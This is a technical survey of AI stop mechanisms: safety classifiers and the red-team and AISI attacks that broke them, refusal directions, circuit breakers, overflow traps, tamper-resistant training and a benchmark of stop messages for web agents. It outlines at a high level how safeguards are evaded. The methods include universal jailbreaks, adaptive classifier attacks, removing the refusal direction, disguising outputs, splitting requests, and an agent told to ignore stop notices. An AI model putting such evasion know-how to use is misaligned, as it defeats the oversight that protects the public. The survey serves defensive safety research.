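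Attackers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine answered more than six questions by that standard. When an answer needed as much detail as the unguarded model would give, the best report answered five questions, and the best attacker answered six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied.

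The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. With the same rules on weapons, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic and blocked more of a sample of attacks that people had tried on the prototype. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both mistaken refusals and missed attacks. However, nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the improved system, so the comparison overstates how well it resists attack.

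Anthropic's main automated test used classifiers built only against chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post accompanying the paper, reports 10,000 attacks. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safety training alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That is too few to rule out chance, although the rise was more noticeable in harmless questions about chemistry. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

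These success rates reflect both refusals and halts. A smaller comparison, using a tenth of the prompts from the human test of the prototype, separates the two. With safety training alone, 14 per cent of these attacks succeeded. The figure is low, probably because attackers had already reworded their questions to avoid the classifiers. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that passed the input check and would otherwise have succeeded. It might also have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier blocked first.

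In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got the model to answer all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have repaired weaknesses as they appeared. However, a real attacker has more than a week.

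All these tests used a chatbot and a fixed list of questions, so they give little indication of how often an output classifier would halt an agent in time. An agent may cause harm through a long series of clicks that each look ordinary.

### The 2026 successor

The 2025 output classifier assessed an answer without the question that prompted it, which made some harmful answers hard to recognise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which scores each part of the answer together with the conversation before it. In their tests, the exchange classifier failed about half as often per attempt as the older design but took 50 per cent more computation to run.

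To reduce the cost, they divided the work into two stages. A very cheap detector scores every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a larger classifier. Because an alarm at the first stage only leads to a closer check, the developers can set its threshold low without causing many false stops. For the conversations it passes on, the system combines the two raw scores:

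final score = 0.55 × detector + 0.45 × classifier.

The detector uses activations that the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. In tests on recorded attacks, the detector and the classifier together perform better than either alone. They tend to make different mistakes, so one often catches what the other misses.

During training, the developers steady the detector's running score by averaging it over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word cannot halt an answer. The live system uses a similar running average. Averaging also means the score takes a few more tokens to rise when the text turns harmful.

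In their other change, Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the positions where the detector's score is highest. This matters when two answers share a harmless opening paragraph and only one later turns dangerous. If every position had equal weight, the two labels would pull the score for that opening towards one half. With the new weighting, the detector can treat the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the dangerous part begins.

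Paid attackers tested four systems, this time with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk failures found | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
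| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with activation detector | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the last system. They found one failure, after 30 hours, and none of them got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model.

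The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but they measured the older design at 0.073 per cent themselves, so the like-for-like reduction is much smaller. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's lower failure rate is based on a single failure. If attackers had found four in the same number of attempts, the rate would have been 2.0 per 100,000, slightly worse than the older design's. The systems also guarded different models, and the payments and questions changed between tests.

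### What later tests broke

The paid attackers did not represent the most capable people. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, which had no activation detector, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic changed the design in response.

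AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) is the latest independent test with published success rates for the classifiers themselves. It describes an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI tested the attack on harmful questions not used to develop it, and scored each answer by the share of specific technical details it contained.

| Defence | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question |
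|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, before the attack | 0% | Not given |
| Anthropic's classifiers, attack alone | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, attack with basic prompting | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

These rates far exceed the 4.4 per cent in Anthropic's own automated test, mainly because the attack adapted to the classifier, whereas Anthropic's attacks were a fixed set. The rates do not measure what an ordinary criminal could achieve, because AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Each run also took more than 600,000 queries from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On a normal account, the alarms would probably have led to a ban long before the attack succeeded. Both companies have since added countermeasures.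 AISI expects that better classifiers alone will not be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

A wider AISI review suggests that safeguards are improving. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

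Tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 follow the same pattern. Before its release, Anthropic and outside testers, including AISI, attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually and doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Andre Hall of the bug-bounty firm 0DIN gives independent counts in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026). Of the jailbreaks the firm already knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew before the firm had finished testing. The counts reflect the models' safety training as well as the classifiers.

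A good classifier can fail because of the software around it. In the 2025 test, one attacker appeared to have a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered a fault that let up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, reach the user after the classifier had fired. Measuring a classifier's accuracy would not have revealed a more basic failure. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as described in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026), disclosed that the filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms that its contractors used.

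### Why no program can judge every program

Every classifier tested so far has let something through, and results from the theory of computation explain why no classifier can be perfect in general. The oldest is Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

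Rice's theorem extends the proof to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. If "does harm" is such a property, no program can always decide correctly whether a given program does harm.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016; published in a journal in 2021) makes the argument directly for harm. For any program *T* that does no harm itself, one can build a second program that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if *T* finishes. A checker that could always tell whether the second program will do harm could therefore always tell whether *T* finishes, and Turing proved that no such checker can exist.

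The proof concerns a checker that must give a correct answer about every possible program in finite time, although the programs may use unlimited time and memory. A kill switch can relax each of these requirements.

A checker that halts every program it cannot show to be harmless may never miss a harmful one. Rice's theorem then guarantees only that it will also halt some harmless programs. The loss is small if those are strange programs that nobody wants to run, but the switch is worthless if they include most useful software. The theorem does not determine which is the case.

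A kill switch also does not have to handle every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applies the halting problem to machines that make moral decisions. It notes that an algorithm can still answer correctly for some inputs, even though any algorithm must fail on infinitely many others. A company can restrict an agent to a small set of actions whose effects its engineers have checked.

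A switch that monitors a system avoids the halting problem because it does not have to predict everything the system will ever do. A timer can halt any program after a minute without analysing it. An output classifier scores a finite text that already exists, and the program around an agent can hold back each action until a check has finished. Judging what a text would help someone do is still difficult.

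### Disguised and divided content

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) distinguishes semantic censorship, which forbids a meaning in whatever form it appears, from syntactic censorship, which forbids particular strings of text. A model that follows instructions well enough can rewrite its answer in a form that the recipient knows how to reverse, and the result may look like ordinary prose or nonsense to a monitor that checks only the output. The same string could be harmless to one reader and give dangerous instructions to another. The paper concludes that no output monitor can enforce a rule about meaning in every case.

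Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a monitor can fail even if it interprets every answer perfectly. A person may ask for several pieces of acceptable information and combine them into something forbidden, and a monitor that judges each answer separately would find nothing to stop. They therefore want developers to treat this as a computer security problem and work to control and limit the risks, instead of hoping that a better classifier will solve it.

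The first argument depends on the model being able to disguise an answer without spoiling it, and current evidence suggests that disguise makes answers much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, on which it normally scores 74.2 per cent. Under two kinds of disguise that attackers had used, it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent. Someone who cannot check the chemistry would struggle to use answers that are wrong so often. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gap between those two scores also suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less, and more capable models may be better at them.

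The argument also assumes that the monitor checks only the output. An exchange classifier checks the user's messages too, and a request to disguise the output usually has to appear there. A monitor can also halt text it cannot interpret. This would cause some false stops, for example when a programmer asks for help with encoded data, but such requests are rare in many services.

Content requested in pieces is harder to stop because doing so requires a record of what each person has asked over time. AISI recommends keeping such a record for other reasons. A person can also spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. But they must know which pieces to ask for and how to assemble them, and a novice lacks that knowledge.

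Even an imperfect switch can obstruct a process with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful attacker, who got detailed answers to 60 per cent of the questions. If a weapon required ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the chances were independent, the probability of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next. An attacker can also retry a failed step or look for the answer elsewhere. The real protection is therefore smaller, and a universal jailbreak removes it.

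### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers want a monitor to use much less computing than the model it guards, as the fall from 100 to 3.5 in the computing used by Anthropic's classifiers shows. Ball and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference creates a weakness. They assume, as most modern cryptography does, that some problems take a lot of computing by any method. If so, a harmful request could be written in a form that the model has enough computing power to interpret, but that a filter with less computing power could not distinguish from a harmless request.

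Ball and colleagues prove that for some models no efficient input filter can work, and they identify a setting in which filtering outputs is infeasible too. These filters have only black-box access, meaning they can read the model's inputs and outputs but not its activations or weights. Ball and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot make a system safe by leaving judgement to a filter separate from the model.

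The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. A filter that fails on specially constructed messages may still stop nearly all the harmful requests that people actually send. A service that doesn't need messages constructed this way can reject everything that resembles them, including harmless messages. A developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, at least for the few conversations that a less demanding check has flagged, but would then save less computation.

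The remaining option is to give the detector more than black-box access. Anthropic's newest system already does this in part, because its first stage reads the model's activations. If the model has to work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it, that meaning may be present in its activations even when the text conceals it. The proof does not cover such a detector, but the detector may still miss the meaning.

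## Stops built into the model's internal representations

Anthropic's newest classifiers read a model's activations, but a separate program does the stopping. Other designs build the stop into the network, so that its computation breaks down when the model begins processing a forbidden subject. The developer must first find out how the network represents that subject.

### Concepts as directions

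A language model processes each token in a series of layers. At each layer, its activations for that token form a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers hypothesize that a concept such as truth, humour or harm corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the more a text involves the concept, the further its points lie along that direction.

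Averaging is a simple way to find a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions.

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, with a harmless average of (1, 2) and a harmful average of (4, 6). Then *r* is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. A text's score, which measures how far it lies along *r*, is 3 times its first number plus 4 times its second, all divided by 5. The harmless average scores 2.2 and the harmful average 7.2. A new text at (4, 5) scores 6.4, so a trigger with a threshold of 5 would fire on it.

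### The refusal direction

A developer can also use a direction to change what the model does. Arditi and colleagues added the direction *r* to the activations of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and the models refused harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it was unable to provide the information and that yoga could be dangerous.

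Removing the direction made the models answer more harmful requests. On a set of 159 such requests, the share answered by the largest model, Qwen 72B, rose from 8.5 to 78 per cent. For Llama-2 70B, it rose from 0 to only 4.4 per cent with the model's standard safety instructions but reached 62.9 per cent without them, and someone running their own copy can leave them out.

Because refusal is concentrated in a single direction, it is easy to control and to disable. A developer can find the direction with only a few hundred examples, then switch refusal on by adding it to the model's activations. Anyone else with the weights can find the direction just as easily and remove it, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

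A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. But adding any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and some components of refusal remain after a direction is removed. Developers still use the averaging method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

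Harmfulness and refusal seem to have separate directions in a model's internal representations. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which the harmfulness signal could persist even when a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. A kill switch that monitors the harmfulness direction might therefore catch a jailbreak that one monitoring the refusal direction would miss.

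### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer lead to a harmful continuation. The method needs two training sets. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without safety training. The "retain set" contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

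Some models, such as Llama-3, already refuse most harmful requests, so the activations that produce a harmful answer rarely occur. For these models, Zou and colleagues remove the requests from the circuit breaker set and keep only the harmful answers, so that the mechanism is trained on text the model would produce only if it failed to refuse. They also add refusals to the retain set so that the model keeps its existing safety training.

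During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model being changed. If *h* stands for the original activations and *h*′ for the new ones, the two quantities to minimise are

*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) on harmful text,

*L*ᵣ = ‖*h* − *h*′‖ on ordinary text.

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original activations on a harmful answer are (3, 4), training might move them to (4, −3). The cosine is then (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0, and the later layers no longer receive the pattern they would have used to produce the next harmful sentence. The maximum with zero keeps training from pushing the arrows beyond a right angle. The term *L*ᵣ is the distance between the old and new activations on ordinary text, so minimising it keeps those activations almost unchanged.

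Training minimises a weighted sum:

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*)*L*ₛ + *α*(*t*/2*T*)*L*ᵣ,

where *t* is the current step, *T* the total number of steps and *α* a constant. At first only the harmful text counts, and by the end both terms have equal weight. The process took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

When the mechanism fires, the answer turns into meaningless text. This can happen after the model has begun to comply, though in some of the examples the activations changed before the model had written anything. The mechanism sends no stop signal to the model or the program around it, so the model may keep producing nonsense until it reaches a length limit. An agent's garbled command will usually fail, but the session stays open and the agent may try again.

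Zou and colleagues also tested a version that does halt. A small classifier, called a probe, checks the activations at every token of the answer. When it detects harm, the surrounding program ends the answer and displays a refusal. They compared the designs on Llama-3-8B, using plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. They set the probes to interrupt as many ordinary requests as the circuit breakers did.

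| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused or garbled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Simple probe that halts | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Larger probe that halts | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% | 6.2% |

The circuit breakers performed best, but the larger probe came close and can stop the model cleanly. Neither probe was tested against an attacker who knew about it, so their figures are probably too favourable. In a broader test with ten settings, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent on Llama-3 and from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent on Mistral-7B. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than one per cent.

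Legitimate users were affected more than one would expect from those scores. On 500 ordinary requests from real conversations, the share that Llama-3 refused or garbled rose by four percentage points, which would mean 40,000 more interruptions a day in a service with a million such requests daily. Mistral's rate rose less, from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent.

Circuit breakers also worked on a simple agent. Out of 100 harmful requests that called for a tool, such as sending a fraudulent email, Llama-3 complied with 58 without circuit breakers and 8 with them. When the test forced the model to begin with a tool call, it complied with 82 and 14. Its score on legitimate tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. However, the test used single calls, and many of the harmful requests were explicit. Zou and colleagues found that protection against one kind of harm depended largely on how closely the training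 examples matched it, so the mechanism would probably need training examples of data harvesting to stop the agent that copies a university's staff list.

### What later tests found

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 per cent success rate for an attacker with access to the model's internals. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6 per cent for the same general type of attack on Llama-3. The attack requires a copy of the model, so the result is weak evidence of what users could do if they can only type messages to a company's service.

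Long conversations are a more practical problem, because Zou and colleagues concentrated on single exchanges. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), 54.2 per cent of automated multi-message attacks on Llama-3 with circuit breakers were scored as successes, although the exact figure is uncertain because the automatic scorers sometimes made mistakes. In *D-Judge* (2026), circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of five other multi-message attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6 to 17.0 per cent. The two tests used different attacks and scoring, but both rates are far above the original 3.8 per cent.

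*D-Judge* also shows how a developer might use circuit breakers now, as one layer among several. Its own defence rewrites the model's answers to disrupt an attacker's attempts to refine a request. That defence alone allowed 10.7 per cent of attacks to succeed, and combining it with circuit breakers reduced the figure to 3.0 per cent. Anthropic's 2026 system is closer to the halting probe.

Other researchers still alter the activations directly. *AnchorRep* (2026), which presents a newer defence of this type, also reports the share of harmless prompts that produce garbled text, a measure earlier tests often lacked. In its tests, some settings stopped every attack only because the model could no longer answer even safe questions coherently. A test that looks only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss this failure, since a garbled answer contains no refusal.

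Circuit breaking also leaves the underlying ability in the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used it to lock a capability behind a password, and attempts to recover the capability, including fine-tuning, restored at most 19 per cent of it. However, the model performed almost as well as the original when given the password, and removing the added component stopped the rerouting.

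### Self-Destruct

Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, make the model crash by exploiting the limits of its number format. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so every format has a largest value. In BF16, which many language models use, that value is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. A multiplication that exceeds this limit overflows, and the computer records the result as infinity. Later steps then perform undefined operations, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, and the computer marks the results as "not a number".

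The trap is in one attention head, a component that relates tokens by multiplying a "query" computed from one token by a "key" computed from another. Katz and colleagues look for directions along which the activations of harmless prompts are close to zero, then select those along which harmful prompts have the largest values. They add very large weights along these directions to both the query and the key.

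Suppose the added weight is 10¹⁸, the value used for Llama-3.2-1B, and *a* is a text's activation along the trap direction. If we ignore the head's ordinary weights, the query and the key are both 10¹⁸ × *a*, so their product is 10³⁶ × *a*², which overflows when *a* exceeds about 18.4. The activations in this table are invented.

| Text | *a* | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 | The model works normally |
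| Hospital guidance on poisoning | 5 | 2.5 × 10³⁷ | No overflow, but a distorted value in this head |
| Instructions for a weapon | 20 | 4 × 10³⁸ | Overflow |

The hospital guidance avoids a crash, but its product is still far larger than the values the head normally handles. Distortions like this might explain some of the accuracy that several models lost on harmless questions.

The effect of an overflow depends on how the software picks the next token. Most services choose at random according to the model's probabilities. An overflow leaves no valid probabilities, so the program raises an error and generation halts. Software that always takes the highest-scoring token may instead repeat one symbol, and Llama-3 prints a row of exclamation marks. Katz and colleagues used this second method so that crashes would not end their tests. They also processed one prompt at a time, so the tests do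 not show how an error would affect other users' requests on a busy server.

The trap usually fires before the model has produced any text, so most of its stops are refusals rather than halts partway through a response. In an agent, it could also fire later, when a web page or tool result brings in harmful material, but the experiments did not include agents.

Katz and colleagues built the traps from 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts and tested ten models from five families. The table shows their average results over four sets of attacks and four sets of ordinary questions, each with 100 prompts.

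| Model | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Ordinary questions refused, before → after | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 13.3% → 5.8% | 0% → 3.5% | −1.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 10.8% → 6.5% | 0% → 0% | +17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% → 11.8% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% → 6.3% | 2.0% → 20.8% | +3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% → 8.3% | 0.5% → 3.8% | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8% → 2.0% | 0% → 7.5% | −3.8 |
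| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 4.3% | 0% → 12.8% | −5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.5% | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.5% → 4.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% | +1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.3% → 2.0% | 0% → 6.0% | −4.0 |

Fewer attacks succeeded on every model, but the trap was much more selective on some models than on others. Llama-3.2-3B refused 36 of 100 questions about everyday physical tasks. Prompts that tried to override the model's instructions were the hardest to stop. Their success rate fell only from 21 to 20 per cent on Mistral-7B and rose from 13 to 18 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B, although with 100 prompts such small differences may be due to chance.

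The accuracy figures may also be unreliable. A trap cannot teach a model science, so Falcon3-7B's large gain probably came from how the test handled its answers. Without the trap, Llama-3.2-3B got only 7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, well below the score expected from guessing.

The trap can respond to a chosen phrase instead of a harmful subject. Katz and colleagues trained it on harmless sentences, some of which ended in "CRASH THE SYSTEM". On new sentences, it fired more often with the phrase than without it, by 100 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and 97 in Qwen2.5-3B. They propose this as a way to identify a model, but anyone who knew the phrase could also use it as a kill switch.

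The trap that blocks harmful text also prevents fine-tuning. Every attempt failed at the first step, on both harmless and harmful data, because the huge weights made the training calculations undefined. This stops a criminal who doesn't know about the trap, but also a hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own records. Like the refusal direction, the trap is fragile because it is concentrated in one place. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that an informed person with the weights can find the altered values and undo the change fairly easily.

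Tests on several types of graphics processor and on Apple's chips gave the same results. Katz and colleagues did not test compressed versions of the models, which store numbers in smaller formats and which people often use to run models on their own computers. A trap set for one format may not work in another.

### When the trigger is harmful retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a person who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards with a few steps of fine-tuning. Some developers therefore make retraining the trigger. The model works normally as released, but it resists training for a harmful purpose or stops working properly when trained that way.

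In work begun in 2022 and published as *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea of making harmful retraining require so much data or computing that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch. Their method simulates an adversary's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's starting weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. In a small experiment, a language model could still learn to classify people's professions but largely failed to learn to identify their gender. The model learns the blocked task badly but, despite the name, does not destroy itself or halt.

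Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the approach to large language models and reported much greater resistance to tampering. However, Wang, Zhu and Wang later compared existing defences in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) and found that most failed under more intensive retraining: the models became harmful and kept their general abilities. In response, they propose SEAM, a method that makes the model lose those abilities as it learns to be harmful.

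SEAM works on gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a set of examples, and training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of harmful retraining, of size *η*, changes the error on ordinary text by approximately

−*η*(*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ).

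If both gradients have length 1, the product in brackets is their cosine. With a cosine of 0.8 and a step of 0.1, the ordinary error falls by 0.08, so the harmful training even helps the model with normal work. With a cosine of −0.8, the ordinary error rises by 0.08 at each such step. SEAM prepares the model for this by minimising

*L* = *L*ᵤ + *L*ₚ + 0.01 × cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ₒ).

The last term, the cosine term, pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues left it out, harmful retraining no longer destroyed the model's abilities. *L*ᵤ makes the model worse at producing harmful text from the start, so an adversary needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. *L*ₚ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its ordinary abilities stable.

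In one test, researchers prepared Llama-2-7B with seven categories of harm and then retrained it on seven others. Harmfulness is the average score a classifier gives the model's answers, and ability is the model's average score on four general tests.

| Harmful retraining | Unprotected: harmfulness | Unprotected: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
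| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The strongest retraining reduced the protected model to near guessing on some of the tests. The weakest retraining gave the least favourable result for SEAM. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent while its ability stays above 30 per cent, and the protected model narrowly met both conditions after this retraining. When they mixed 20 per cent harmful examples into ordinary training data, harmfulness rose only to 9.5 per cent and ability stayed at 50.8 per cent, so the model resisted the harmful training without collapsing.

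SEAM allows legitimate retraining, which Self-Destruct blocks. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the protected model scored about the same as the unprotected one. It scored 94.4 per cent on judging the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 94.0 per cent for the unprotected model, and 17.3 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 18.8 per cent. Training on 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions didn't damage it either, and its mistaken refusals fell from 16 to 8 per cent.

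Wang and colleagues tested five models with three to eight billion parameters and left much larger ones to future work. They tried some attacks adapted to the defence, but not a full range of methods for teaching a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a related design in *CTRAP*. Wang and colleagues describe it as training the model to repeat a fixed token once harmful fine-tuning begins.

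A collapse also destroys only one copy of the model. The adversary loses time and computing power but can start again from the original download. And because retraining triggers the collapse, SEAM has no separate mechanism to halt the released model when a jailbreak gets it to write something harmful, and relies instead on the model's training to refuse.

### Choosing among the designs

| Design | What happens when it triggers | Effect on legitimate use | If someone else holds the weights |
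|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the refusal direction | The model writes a refusal | It refuses harmless requests if the trigger is wrong | They can remove the direction |
| Probe that halts | A program ends the answer | 6.2% of ordinary requests refused on Llama-3 | They can run the model without the probe |
| Circuit breakers | The text becomes meaningless | 6.2% refused or garbled on Llama-3 | Attacks with internal access succeeded in 100% of cases |
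| Self-Destruct | An error, or one symbol repeated | 0 to 20.8% of ordinary questions refused; no fine-tuning possible | An informed holder can undo it |
| SEAM | The retrained copy loses its abilities | Little change, and ordinary fine-tuning works | It resisted most tested retraining, but the original copy survives |

A company that keeps its weights private can ignore the last column unless someone steals them. For such a company, the halting probe has practical advantages over circuit breakers, even though it let more attacks through. It sends the surrounding program a definite signal, so the program can close an agent's session or call a person, and engineers can replace a faulty probe without retraining the model.

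A company that publishes its weights cannot count on anyone running the probe, so any protection has to be built into the weights. Of these designs, only those triggered by retraining are meant to withstand someone who has the weights and wants to change them, and even those only make the change harder.

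## Stop messages that the system reads

A stop message is text meant to make an agent abandon its task, placed where the agent will read it. The owner of a university website, for example, can post one without access to the agent.

### Delivery and compliance

A stop message can fail because the agent never receives it. The agent may skip the page that carries the message, cut the page short to save space, or convert it into a form that leaves the message out. These are failures of delivery. The agent may also read the message and carry on, which is a failure of compliance. If *d* is the share of harmful runs in which the agent receives the message, and *c* the share of those in which it then stops, then

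share of harmful runs halted = *d* × *c*.

A message that stops 80 per cent of the agents that read it, but reaches only half of them, halts 40 per cent.

KILLBENCH (Lee and colleagues) measures only whether agents obey a stop message once they have read it. The test program inserts the message into the second page the agent visits and converts every page to text in the same way, so any agent that gets that far reads it. The halt rates are therefore an upper limit on what the same message would achieve on a real website.

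### How the benchmark works

KILLBENCH has 550 harmful tasks of eight kinds. It takes 50 tasks each on bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation from SafeArena, an earlier benchmark for web agents. Lee and colleagues added 100 tasks each on collecting personal data, writing socially divisive content and scanning a website for vulnerabilities. In the data tasks, the agent has to copy staff details from a mock university's website, much like the harvesting agent in the earlier examples. KILLBENCH also includes 250 legitimate tasks from SafeArena.

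Lee and colleagues reworded each of 55 direct requests with ten known jailbreak patterns and kept only the wordings that got past GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so that agents would not refuse at the start.

They tested four kinds of agent:

- a default agent that reads pages as text
- a multimodal agent that also works from images of the page
- an agent whose operator has given it standing instructions to ignore any text on a page that tells it to stop
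- an "uncensored" agent, which runs on a version of the open model Qwen3.5 with its safety training stripped out

The first three agents each ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. With the uncensored agent, that makes 13 combinations of agent and model for every message.

Each run has one of four outcomes: the agent refuses before it sees the message, halts as soon as it has read the message, halts later with part of the task done, or never halts. A language model labels the refusals, and its labels closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 100 steps. A refusal counts as a halt only if the agent doesn't resume, because the software around the model retries up to three times when the model declines.

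The main measure leaves out the runs in which the agent had already refused:

halt rate = runs halted on reading the message / (all runs − runs refused beforehand).

With one of the messages, for example, the default agent on GPT-5.2 refused 24.18 per cent of the tasks before reading the message and halted on reading it in 62.75 per cent. The halt rate excludes the tasks refused beforehand, so it is 62.75 / 75.82, or 82.76 per cent.

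### Four kinds of message

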